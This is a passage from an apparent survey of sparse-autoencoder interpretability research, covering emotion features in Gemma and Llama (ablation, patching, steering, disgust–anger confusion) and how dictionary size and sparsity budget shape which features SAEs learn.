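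pₑ = |wₑ| / (sum of |w| over the six emotions)

They then calculated the normalised entropy of the shares:

H = −(sum of pₑ ln pₑ) / ln 6

H is 0 if the feature affects only one emotion and 1 if it affects all six equally. Suppose ablating a feature changes the logit for anger by 2.0 and each of the others by 0.1. The shares are 0.8 for anger and 0.04 for each of the rest, and H is about 0.46. A feature that affects anger and disgust equally and nothing else has a lower H, ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 0.39. Selecting features with low H therefore favours those that affect few emotions, and can keep one that does not distinguish anger from disgust.

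The team fitted two overlapping bell curves to the entropy values and kept the features in the lower-entropy group. Finally, they ranked these features by the size of their effect and ablated the top one, then the top two, and so on up to the top 30. They kept the smallest set at which the combined effect stopped growing.

This left an average of 251 features per model, or 3.3 per layer for each emotion. The total ranged from 121 in Gemma 2 2B to 518 in one analysis of a Gemma 3 model. The table's averages cover 11 combinations of model and SAE because the team used two sparsity settings for the Gemma 3 models.

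| Emotion | Features | Average effect of one feature on the emotion's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 33.6 | 1.04 |
| Surprise | 34.1 | 1.10 |
| Anger | 39.7 | 0.56 |
| Joy | 56.1 | 0.51 |
| Sadness | 56.3 | 0.38 |
| Disgust | 71.5 | 0.28 |

Shu and colleagues call an emotion concentrated if a few features with strong effects represent it. They describe fear as the most concentrated, although surprise is almost as concentrated in these averages. Disgust is the most spread out, with about twice as many features as fear, each about a quarter as strong. Anger falls in between.

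### Removing and transplanting emotion features

The team next tested whether the selected features could change the model's answer as well as its logits. They ablated all of an emotion's features in one layer and counted how many correct answers changed to another emotion. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the earliest emotion features changed fewer than 20 per cent of correct answers, while ablating those in the final layers changed up to about 80 per cent.

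The 80 per cent figure is strong evidence that the model's answer depends on these features. But features in the last layers are close to the output, so some of them may only raise the score of the word "anger" after earlier layers have recognised the emotion. This would fit the finding by Arad and colleagues that output features are most common in late layers. The 80 per cent figure also comes from features chosen for their effect on the logits, so some answers were likely to change, and the paper gives no comparison with the same number of random features.

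Across the models, ablation changed the most answers for fear, the fewest for disgust, and the second fewest for surprise. Shu and colleagues suggest that disgust and surprise depend on several routes through the model. Another possible explanation is that the test included only answers that were correct before ablation. Models often get disgust and surprise wrong, so the texts they get right may be unusually clear cases, where the model favors one word by a wide margin and ablation is less likely to change its answer.

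To see how the layers work together, the team ablated an emotion's features in one layer and then restored its features in the next layer that had any to their original values. The recovered share of the effect is

recovery = (logit after restoring − logit after ablation) / (original logit − logit after ablation)

In Gemma 2 2B, ablating one layer's fear features lowered the logit for "fear" by an average of 1.28, and restoring the next group reversed 1.10 of that drop. Across all the models, recovery averaged 91 per cent for fear, 80 per cent for anger and 65 per cent for disgust. Restoring features that raise a logit would increase it in any case, so recovery alone does not show that one group acts through the next. However, ablating the earlier group also reduced the activation of the later one, which supports the idea that the groups form a chain.

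In the patching test, researchers recorded the values of one emotion's features on texts about that emotion, then inserted them while the model processed texts about another. If the model's answer changed to the first emotion, the features were enough to produce it. This worked best for fear, followed by sadness, and worst for disgust. Inserting disgust features often changed the answer to "anger".

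### Why models take disgust for anger

Shu and colleagues found two links between the features for anger and disgust. The two sets share some members, which the team measured with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = number of features in both sets / number in either set

The overlap index for anger and disgust averaged 0.12, the highest of any pair. The index is low whenever one set of features is much larger than the other, so even a low value can reflect substantial overlap. Gemma 2 2B had 13 features for anger and 38 for disgust, and its index of 0.19 corresponds to about 8 shared features, since 8 / (13 + 38 − 8) ≈ 0.19. More than half of that model's anger features therefore also counted as disgust features. The index was lower in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, at 0.065.

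The disgust and anger features also tend to be active on the same texts. Their average strengths had a correlation of 0.48 across texts, compared with 0.30 for joy and surprise, the next most closely linked pair.

Together with the difference in strength, this could explain why a model labels a disgusted text as angry. Suppose the text activates three disgust features and two anger features, each feature has the average effect from the table, and the effects add up. The logit for "disgust" rises by 3 × 0.28 = 0.84 and the logit for "anger" by 2 × 0.56 = 1.12. If the two logits were otherwise equal, the model would answer "anger" even though more disgust features were active.

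Shu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the overlap between disgust and anger may reflect mixed feelings in the texts rather than a fault in the model. A writer who reports disgust at someone's cruelty is probably angry as well, but each text has only one label. Earlier studies also found that human annotators often mark the two emotions together. Mixed feelings alone would not explain why the models' errors lean towards anger.

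The explanation also works less well for other emotions. The models' average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.42 for disgust and 0.32 for surprise, but 0.73 or more for fear, joy and sadness. Surprise scored worst even though its features are concentrated, and sadness scored well even though its features are weak and scattered, so concentration alone does not predict which emotions the models score poorly on. To explain the low score for surprise, Shu and colleagues point to its features being active together with those for joy.

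### Strengthening weak features

If weak disgust features cause the errors, strengthening those features should reduce the errors. The team multiplied the disgust features' values at one late layer by a number α. A feature at zero stays at zero, so this changes only texts on which the features already fire. Averaged over the models, the F1 score for disgust rose from about 0.4 to 0.6, levelling off at around α = 8. Scores for most other emotions changed little.

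The effect depended on the layer. In Llama, multiplying the disgust features by 8 raised the score for disgust from 0.49 to 0.62 at layer 27 but lowered it to 0.29 at layer 30. At layer 34 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying the surprise features by 8 reduced the score for surprise from 0.34 to 0.21 and the average for the other emotions from 0.63 to 0.48. Surprise features were weakly active on many texts about other emotions, so multiplying them made the model favor "surprise" over the correct answer.

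The team then used labelled examples to learn a separate multiplier for each selected feature, without changing the model's weights. The average F1 score across the six emotions rose from 0.60 to 0.70. The score for disgust rose to 0.68 and the score for surprise to 0.47. On two outside datasets, the averages rose from 0.41 to 0.46 and from 0.43 to 0.49. Scores on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Contrast directions with learned strengths improved scores less on the main data, but they did better on one outside dataset for most models.

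The multipliers might have raised the score only by linking particular words to labels. To check this, the team removed texts containing words or two-word phrases strongly associated with one emotion, and made the labels equally common. The score still rose from 0.54 to 0.65, which is good evidence that the models had information about disgust and surprise that their normal answers did not fully reflect.

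### Recognising anger and writing angrily

All these experiments test the model's choice among six words. The team selected the features by their effect on those words at the last token of a single prompt. A feature that affects this choice might have no effect when the model summarises an angry letter or replies to it. The six-word limit also hides other answers, since a model that was more likely to write "frustration" still counts as choosing "anger" or "disgust".

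The team partly addressed the first concern by testing the learned multipliers on three other wordings of the question. Scores for disgust and surprise improved in all seven models. The average over the six emotions improved in every model except the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, where it fell from 0.64 to 0.61. The new prompts still asked the model to name an emotion, so the results do not show what the features do in other tasks.

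Naming someone's anger is also different from writing angrily, and a model may use different features for the two. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that ablating one French feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's production of French but left its understanding of French intact. Similarly, ablating an anger feature might stop a model from writing furious replies without making it worse at recognising a furious customer. Shu and colleagues' experiments don't rule out the opposite pattern for their features, in which ablation would impair the model's recognition of anger but not its ability to write angrily.

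Text-to-speech models give a clearer view of production, because they can say the same sentence in an angry or a neutral voice. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the part of a speech model that plans the utterance before another part generates the sound. They compared angry and neutral versions of the same sentences in the same voices. Six features fired in every angry version and in none of the neutral ones. To make neutral speech sound angry, the team added all six directions at equal strength:

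x′ = x + α(d₁ + d₂ + … + d₆)

A negative α made angry speech more neutral. On an automatic measure of similarity to real angry recordings, the six features scored 0.912, a contrast direction 0.910 and six random features 0.892. These scores are too close to show much, but twenty human listeners heard a clear difference when they rated how accurately the speech expressed the intended emotion, on a scale from 0 to 5. Across the emotions tested, the selected features scored 3.22, contrast directions 3.10 and random features 1.82.

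The selected features therefore affect how the speech sounds, and steering with arbitrary features does not have the same effect. Whether the selected features are specific to anger is less certain, because Du and colleagues chose them by comparing angry speech only with neutral speech, and features for general agitation would also pass that test. When the team steered with a single emotion-related feature, the voice became louder and its average pitch rose by 23 hertz, which could make a speaker sound excited as easily as angry.

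## How dictionary size changes which concepts appear

The six features that made a speech model sound angry came from a dictionary of 4,096 features. A dictionary of 500 might have had a single feature for anger and excitement together, and one of 100,000 might have had dozens, each for a different kind of angry speech. Researchers have to choose the size of an SAE's dictionary without knowing how many concepts the model has. If a larger dictionary keeps the concepts of a smaller one and adds rarer ones, the size affects only how many concepts researchers can find. If it replaces them with different concepts, a claim such as "this model has a feature for anger" depends on the dictionary size they chose.

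### One feature becomes several

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same one-layer model and found that single features in the small dictionaries split into several related features in the large ones. They called this feature splitting. Their clearest example was base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third puzzled the team until they decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text.

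These finer distinctions mattered to the model's predictions, which is some evidence that the model itself makes them. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token never directly follows another, and the digit feature gave digits a much lower score as the next token. A feature in the smallest dictionary fired on "the" in mathematical writing and promoted general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the largest dictionary, a version for machine-learning papers promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and a version for physics promoted "Lagrangian".

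The groups did not form a strict tree, because features could merge as well as split between one dictionary size and the next. A narrow feature might therefore come from two broad ones. Bricken and colleagues still found the overall pattern encouraging, because if a small dictionary covers roughly the same concepts as a large one in less detail, it can serve as a summary, and finding the correct number of features matters less. They found nothing in this model that clearly resembled the emotion neurons reported in models of images and text, so their examples do not show how anger would split.

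Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco feature in their 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet split into two in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the 34-million-feature dictionary. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features that splitting did not explain, since the team found nothing related among the nearest features in the smallest dictionary.

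### How common a concept has to be

To see which concepts get a feature, Templeton and colleagues gave the model short phrases that each named one thing, such as a physicist. They took the five features that fired most strongly at the end of the phrase, had Claude describe them, and asked a person whether any description was specific to that thing. They then compared the results with how often each name appeared in text like the SAE's training data. The comparison covered 100 to 200 names each for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

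Common names nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually did not. The point at which a name had an even chance was similar in all four categories, and it followed a simple rule:

frequency for an even chance ≈ 1 / (number of live features)

The measured frequencies were slightly lower than this. Live features are those that ever fire.

| Dictionary | Live features | Even chance for a name that appears about |
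|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. If an SAE also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training data has to grow in proportion.

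The rule suggests that even modest dictionaries should have some feature for anger. The anger feature in GPT-2 Small fires on 0.012 per cent of tokens, or about one in 8,300, and its dictionary has 24,576 features. Templeton and colleagues did not test the rule on that model, but if it holds there, a concept this common is about three times as frequent as it needs to be for an even chance of having a feature. A narrower concept, such as anger at a referee, could easily be too rare for an even chance.

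However, the rule is based on concepts with one-word names, which a computer can count in text. Even those counts were imperfect, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb. A word search would also miss stories in which a character is angry but the text never names the emotion.

When a rare concept lacks a feature, it is also unclear whether the SAE's training data seldom included it or Claude represents it poorly, because the SAEs learned from text much like Claude's own training text. The London boroughs suggest that the SAE's training data is the cause. Claude could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. The remaining boroughs may be represented by combinations of other features. They give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could specify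 with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state.

### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, which they define as unique, complete and atomic. In an atomic set, no feature breaks down into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features, and used two Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 33,000 features.

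Their method, called stitching, copies a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Suppose an activation contains sadness at strength 2. If the smaller dictionary has no feature for sadness, the missing part adds 4 to the squared error, and copying in a sadness feature removes that error. If the smaller dictionary already reconstructs the sadness perfectly, the copied feature adds another 2, and the squared error rises from 0 to 4. The sign of the change therefore shows whether the feature adds information that the smaller dictionary lacks.

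Leask and colleagues call a feature novel if it captures something the smaller dictionary lacks and a reconstruction feature if it repeats what that dictionary already has. Similarity between directions predicted fairly well whether a feature would reduce or increase the error. In GPT-2, features tended to reduce the error if their dot product with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and to increase it otherwise. In Gemma, the threshold was 0.4.

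When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features were novel by this measure. One of them fired on "make sure", and the most similar direction in the smaller dictionary had a dot product of only about 0.3 with it. Copying all the novel features into the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. The smaller dictionary therefore lacked some information entirely, as Templeton and colleagues had found with earthquakes.

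The reconstruction features are a bigger problem for the idea of a canonical set. Swapping them in for their counterparts in the smaller dictionary almost always reduced the number of active features, so the larger dictionary described similar information with fewer features per token. Feature splitting accounted for some of this reduction. But some features in the larger dictionary resembled two or more in the smaller one, which suggested that the larger dictionary had combined them.

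### Why an SAE might learn "blue square"

Leask and colleagues explain such combinations with an example in which a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, and every combination occurs in the data. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two features. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

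Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, but the larger one has a lower sparsity penalty because, as with absorption, it activates one feature with a combined direction instead of two separate features. The SAE therefore lowers its loss by learning a "blue square" feature, even though the language model represents colour and shape independently.

Giving each combination its own feature takes up more of the dictionary. Three colours and three shapes need nine features instead of six, but ten of each need 100 instead of 20. Small dictionaries don't have room for this, so combination features become more likely as the dictionary grows. For emotions, colour might correspond to anger, fear or sadness, and shape to the person who has the emotion, such as the user or a character in a story. A large dictionary could then have one feature for an angry user and another for an angry character,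 but none for anger in general.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real dictionary by training a much smaller SAE on the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and described each direction with about four of them. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", along with electricity, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. It broke a feature for rugby into sports, Ireland and words that start with R.

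GPT-4o mini then read descriptions of a feature's parts and tried to pick the feature from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. The parts also closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained on GPT-2's activations. Leask and colleagues conclude that large dictionaries consist partly of combinations of the features in small ones, and that no single size is likely to give a canonical set of features.

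However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The unexplained part may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The quiz did not test this, because the wrong options were random features and a rough idea of the subject would often be enough to choose the right one. A shared component also does not prove that a feature is a combination. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that a model gives similar directions to concepts with similar effects on its output. If so, a genuine Einstein unit would also point partly towards "scientist".

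### Features that last from one size to the next

Peng and colleagues asked how many features of a small dictionary also appear in every larger one. Their theory of atomic features predicts that many should, because a dictionary of any size should contain the most common atoms. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072 features, on about 90 million embeddings from each of two models, Gemini and Nemotron.

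Two directions matched if their dot product was at least 0.7, and each direction could match only one other in a given dictionary. A direction counted as persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary, which meant five matches for a direction in the dictionary of 4,096. The last column of the table compares two Gemini dictionaries of the same size that started from different random weights.

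| Dictionary size | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Same size, new random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

At 4,096 features, about 70 per cent of directions lasted through a 32-fold increase in size. At 32,768 features the share was lower, but it was nearly as high as the 54 per cent that reappeared when the team repeated the same training with a different random start. The features that fail to persist in large dictionaries thus seem to be mostly those that don't reliably reappear even at the same size. More common features were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

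For comparison, Peng and colleagues clustered the same embeddings with k-means, a standard method. As the number of clusters grew, all of them became smaller, because each text belongs to exactly one cluster. In contrast, large SAE dictionaries had about as many broad features as small ones and added a long tail of narrow features.

In the largest Gemini dictionary, they also identified 114,762 pairs in which a broad feature usually fired whenever a narrower one did. Some pairs formed chains, such as from food to potatoes to hash browns, or from music to jazz to John Coltrane. A language model named the features after reading example texts, but the pairs came from counts over the whole collection.

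### Broad features that disappear and return

Broad features did not always persist in the medium-sized dictionaries. Peng and colleagues embedded 200,000 English words and looked for the feature that best identified words starting with "a". The table shows how many words with four particular beginnings this feature identified in the Gemini dictionaries.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
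|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 features, most of the words that had activated the feature for "a" instead activated separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as". At 131,072, the dictionary had separate features for "a", "ab", "ap" and "as", and the "a" feature fired on nearly all the words again.

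Peng and colleagues explain this with an example about pets. Suppose a model has directions for "pet", "dog" and "cat", all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and every text about a dog or a cat also activates "pet". The features that an SAE learns depend on how many dictionary entries these concepts get.

| Places | Best features | Does one feature fire on all pets? |
|---|---|---|
| One | mostly pet, with a little dog and cat | yes |
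| Two | pet + dog, and pet + cat | no |
| Three | pet, dog and cat | yes |

If every strength is 1, a text about a dog has the activation pet + dog. A single shared feature leaves a squared error of 0.5 on every text. Two combined features leave no error and need only one active feature per text, so they replace the general one. A third feature helps only if strengths vary. For example, a text mainly about keeping pets that mentions one dog might have the activation 2 × pet + dog. The combined feature alone leaves an error of 0.5 on this text, while separate features for pet and dog leave none. The separate features must both be active, however, so the improvement also depends on the sparsity budget.

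The budget of active features may be the main cause. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active features in dictionaries of up to 4,096 features, 64 in the next three sizes and 128 in the two largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries as well, the "a" feature no longer disappeared at middle sizes. Dictionary size alone therefore does not explain why the broad feature returns at the largest sizes.

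The team also tested categories of cities, from continents down to countries, and of living things, from kingdoms down to genera. At every level, the average performance of the best single feature was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries. None of the tests involved emotions. The training data included an emotion-recognition dataset, but it supplied only about 20,000 of the 90 million embeddings.

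### Where the two studies conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the two groups measured different things. Leask and colleagues mainly examined what a larger dictionary adds or combines, while Peng and colleagues measured how much of a smaller dictionary survives in a larger one, so both can be largely right. The 2,974 persistent directions in Gemini's dictionary of 4,096 would make up only 2.3 per cent of the dictionary of 131,072. Even if all of them were atoms, the other 97.7 per cent could still include many combinations like "Einstein". Both groups also accept that small dictionaries are incomplete.

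Leask and colleagues expect even larger dictionaries to keep finding sparser combinations, but Peng and colleagues expect combinations to break up into atoms if the sparsity budget is large enough. Peng and colleagues argue that the San Francisco features in Claude are still combinations because the penalty in that SAE was too strong. In their own Gemini dictionaries, the median dot product between the directions for different beginnings with "a" and other letters fell from 0.144 at 32,768 features to 0.008 at 131,072, as it should if the directions no longer share a common part. The budget also doubled between those two sizes, so this is evidence for the effect of increasing size and budget together.

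The GPT-2 dictionaries did not have that extra budget. They averaged 35 active features at the smallest size and between 39 and 44 at all the others. Leask and colleagues also trained them with a sparsity penalty, which directly favours one active feature over two. TopK has no such penalty, so using fewer features than the budget allows does not by itself lower the SAE's training loss.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that an SAE with an L1 penalty and unlimited room could reach the lowest possible loss by having a separate feature for every activation in its training data, which is the extreme case of splitting. If two features with different directions reconstruct an activation, their values add up to more than the activation's length, just as two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. A single feature that points straight at the activation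 gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. Such a dictionary would have a separate feature for each angry sentence but no general feature for anger. No real dictionary comes close to this size, but the result gives reason to doubt that a large enough SAE with an L1 penalty will learn the true features.

Some concepts may also split into several features because they need more than one direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that, on artificial data, a TopK SAE used about 8 features for a concept that spanned 4 dimensions and about 32 for one that spanned 16.

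The threshold of 0.7 may overstate persistence. A direction made of equal parts anger and road rage has a dot product of √½ ≈ 0.71 with anger, so it would count as a match for the anger feature even if it fired only on road rage. Something similar happened with the feature for the letter "a". At 2,048 features, its direction still had a weight of 0.92 on the "a" direction in the largest dictionary, but it had stopped firing on most words that start with "ab", "ap" or "as".

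Peng and colleagues provide a better check by comparing when features fire. A narrow feature that fires at the same strength as the broad one, but on only a quarter of its texts, would have a correlation of about 0.5 with it, below the 0.7 needed for a match. By this measure, 60 per cent of the Gemini features and 66 per cent of the Nemotron features in the dictionaries of 4,096 were persistent, so most of them had kept their meaning as well as their direction. Persistence measured by direction was still 59 and 64 per cent when the team retrained these dictionaries with a budget of 128, so it did not depend on the budget rising with dictionary size.

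Peng and colleagues used text embeddings, so whether the same holds in the residual stream, where much of the activity concerns grammar and the next word, has not been tested. Running their comparison on GPT-2, with a budget that grows with the dictionary, would show whether "Einstein" eventually splits into simpler features without a meta-SAE.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Researchers who need a broad feature for anger can now also change the training method. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) begin by observing that ordinary SAEs often get worse at practical tasks as they grow, even though their loss improves. They cite Leask and colleagues' finding that only about a third of the features are novel when a dictionary doubles in size. The larger dictionary uses much of its extra room to restate old information more sparsely,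 and it loses general features such as one for punctuation marks.

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. The smallest might be the first 1,000 features, the next the first 4,000, and so on up to the full set. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the features outside it, and the loss adds up all the errors:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

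x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary, and x̂ₙ is the reconstruction from the full one. The formula omits a small extra term that revives dead features.

The added terms discourage a broad feature from being inactive when a narrow one is active. Suppose anger and road rage have directions at right angles, each with strength 1, and the smallest dictionary has a feature for anger but none for road rage. On a text about road rage, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 2 if the anger feature is inactive and 1 if it is active. An ordinary SAE can leave its anger feature inactive without increasing its error, because its road rage feature can supply both directions.

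Bussmann and colleagues saw this problem in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one that fired on "she", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had a feature of its own. Someone who studied only the larger dictionary could have missed that the model treats Lily as a girl's name. In artificial data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary SAE made the same kind of error, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered both the broad and the narrow features.

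On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less well than ordinary SAEs, but they had much less absorption and their feature directions were less similar to one another. They were also better at detecting concepts and at erasing one concept without damaging others, and these scores often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew. This makes them useful for someone who wants features at several levels of generality, but it is weaker evidence that the model itself has those levels, because the training loss would push an SAE to put broad features first whether or not the model organises its concepts that way.

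*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that features within one level can still be redundant or combined, and that different training runs or sparsity budgets may give different features. Matryoshka SAEs also recovered far fewer features than TopK SAEs did in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where the features had no hierarchy. Peng and colleagues think that ordinary SAEs with enough features and a suitable sparsity budget would need less of this built-in structure. For now, few people can train SAEs that large, and a Matryoshka SAE gives them a broad feature at a size they can train.

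### An invented search for anger in three dictionaries

The features and numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 10,000 passages, 1,000 of them angry, and three dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model. The large dictionary appears twice because the two studies suggest different things about what it would contain.

| Dictionary | Best single feature for anger | Angry passages where it fires | Other passages where it fires |
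|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 1,000 features | "strong negative emotion" | 900 | 1,500 |
| Medium, 16,000 features | "complaints about bad service" | 250 | 10 |
| Large, 1 million features, broad feature present | "anger" | 850 | 50 |
| Large, 1 million features, combinations only | "customer angry about a late parcel" | 20 | 0 |

Searching the small dictionary's labels for "anger" finds nothing. Searching by activation finds a feature that fires on 90 per cent of the angry passages, but it fires even more often on passages about fear, grief or disgust. If a researcher steers with this feature, the model's output may sound frightened or tearful instead of angry. The small dictionary combines unpleasant emotions that the model itself keeps separate, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model does not distinguish between them.

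With the medium dictionary, the label search returns features for bad service, family quarrels, political outrage and insults. Each looks convincing because nearly every passage it fires on is angry. But even the best one fires on only a quarter of the angry passages, so the researcher might get the opposite impression, that the model has several kinds of anger and no general concept.

With the large dictionary, the result depends on how the SAE was trained. If the broad feature has returned, the researcher finds it alongside hundreds of narrower ones and can use whichever suits the task. If the dictionary has only combinations, the researcher gets a very long list of features, none of which covers more than 2 per cent of the angry passages. The researcher could not tell which case applied by reading the top examples for a single feature, because they would all be about anger in both cases.

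The researcher may still be able to recover a fairly good direction for general anger from the medium dictionary, even though it has no feature for it. Suppose each of its four features points equally towards anger and towards something of its own, with all these directions at right angles. Each feature then has a dot product of 0.71 with anger. Averaging the four features strengthens the anger component relative to the others, so the dot product rises to 4/√20 ≈ 0.89 once the average is scaled to unit length.

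## How the sparsity budget changes which concepts appear

Averaging several anger features, as in the last example, strengthens whatever they have in common. If they all also pointed slightly towards disgust, the average would too. Features can come to share an extra component like this when an SAE is allowed to use too few of them at once. The result is feature mixing, in which one feature's direction combines several concepts that tend to occur together, or that tend not to occur together.

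Researchers have usually treated the sparsity budget as a free choice. A tighter budget gives shorter, more readable descriptions but less accurate reconstructions, so papers plot sparsity against reconstruction accuracy and let readers pick a point on the curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a correct budget, and that an SAE trained with a different one learns the wrong directions.

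### Why a tight budget tilts the anger feature

Suppose a model represents anger and disgust with directions a and d, both of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE has one feature for each emotion but may use only one feature per text. A fraction p of the texts express anger alone and a fraction q express both, always at strength 1. On a text with both, the SAE can fire the anger feature and reconstruct a, but it misses d, leaving a squared error of 1, so its average squared error across all texts is q.

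If the anger feature is tilted by an angle t towards disgust, its direction becomes cos t × a + sin t × d. Its activation value is the dot product of this direction with the activation vector, and the squared error is the vector's squared length minus the square of that value.

| Text | Activation | Value of the tilted feature | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| anger alone | a | cos t | 1 − cos²t = sin²t |
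| anger and disgust | a + d | cos t + sin t | 2 − (cos t + sin t)² = 1 − sin 2t |

The average error is

p sin²t + q(1 − sin 2t)

and its slope at t = 0 is −2q. A very small tilt costs almost nothing on texts with anger alone, but it helps at once on texts with both. Some tilt therefore always lowers the error, however rare the combination is. The best angle satisfies tan 2t = 2q/p. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 it is about 13 degrees, and the error falls from 0.20 to about 0.15. If the combination were as common as anger alone, the best tilt would be about 32 degrees.

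At a tilt of 13 degrees, the feature's direction is 0.97a + 0.23d. The feature would still fire on angry texts and would probably keep its label, but steering with it would add almost a quarter as much disgust as anger. If the SAE could use both features on the same text, the untilted pair would rebuild every text exactly, so a tilt would not help.

This calculation keeps the disgust feature fixed, but an SAE can move both features, and the one for the rarer emotion may then be distorted more. Suppose 70 per cent of texts express anger alone, 20 per cent express both emotions, and 10 per cent express disgust alone. Tilting the anger feature lowers the error from 0.20 to 0.15 at best, while tilting the disgust feature by 38 degrees towards anger lowers it to 0.04. The disgust feature would then be a nearly equal blend of the two emotions.

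Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for TopK SAEs and any number of concepts whose directions are at right angles. If some inputs contain more concepts than the budget allows, slightly tilting one feature in a dictionary that matches the concepts exactly can always lower the average error. Training would therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it started there.

### Mixing in models with known concepts

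Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on artificial activations generated from concepts they had chosen. The smaller of their two main models had five concepts, with two present on average. One of them, which can stand for anger here, tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. An SAE with a budget of 2 learned all five directions. They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with a budget of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because its budget is an average. The features for the other four concepts all tilted towards anger but not towards one another.

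When the team reversed the correlation, so that anger tended to be absent when the other four concepts were present, the features for those four tilted away from anger. The tilt grew as the correlation became stronger or the budget tighter, and below a budget of 1.7 the features hardly resembled the original concepts. Negative mixing could be more common than positive mixing, since most pairs of topics in language rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter.

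The proof does not fully explain these experiments. It predicts that a feature will tilt towards any concept the SAE sometimes has to leave out, even an unrelated one. But the trained SAEs showed no mixing when concepts were uncorrelated, and negative mixing when the correlation was negative. This is probably because the trained SAEs have an offset, which the proof omits. The offset can supply the average amount of a missing concept, so a feature only has to correct for that concept being more or less common than usual when the feature fires.

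The larger model had 50 concepts, with an average of 11 present at once and random correlations between them. An SAE with a budget of 11 recovered every concept. With a budget of 5, every feature mixed concepts, and the features for common concepts were the worst. With a budget of 18, many features were still correct, but others blended several concepts. This probably happens because a loose budget lets the SAE build the same activation in several ways, so the correct directions lose their advantage.

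Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE from the 50 correct directions and limited it to a budget of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed features. Someone choosing between the two from a plot of error against sparsity would reject the correct dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar conflict when comparing SAE designs on artificial data. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one after another, had the best reconstruction, but Matryoshka SAEs had the best features.

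Starting with too tight a budget can also leave an SAE with wrong features even after the budget is loosened. An SAE whose budget rose gradually from 2 to 11 during training kept many wrong features, while one whose budget fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct ones. Anyone unsure of the right budget would therefore do better to start with a loose one and tighten it.

### Using similarity between directions to choose a budget

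Nobody can compare a real SAE with the correct directions, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. Their measure is

average of |dᵢ · dⱼ| over all pairs of features i and j

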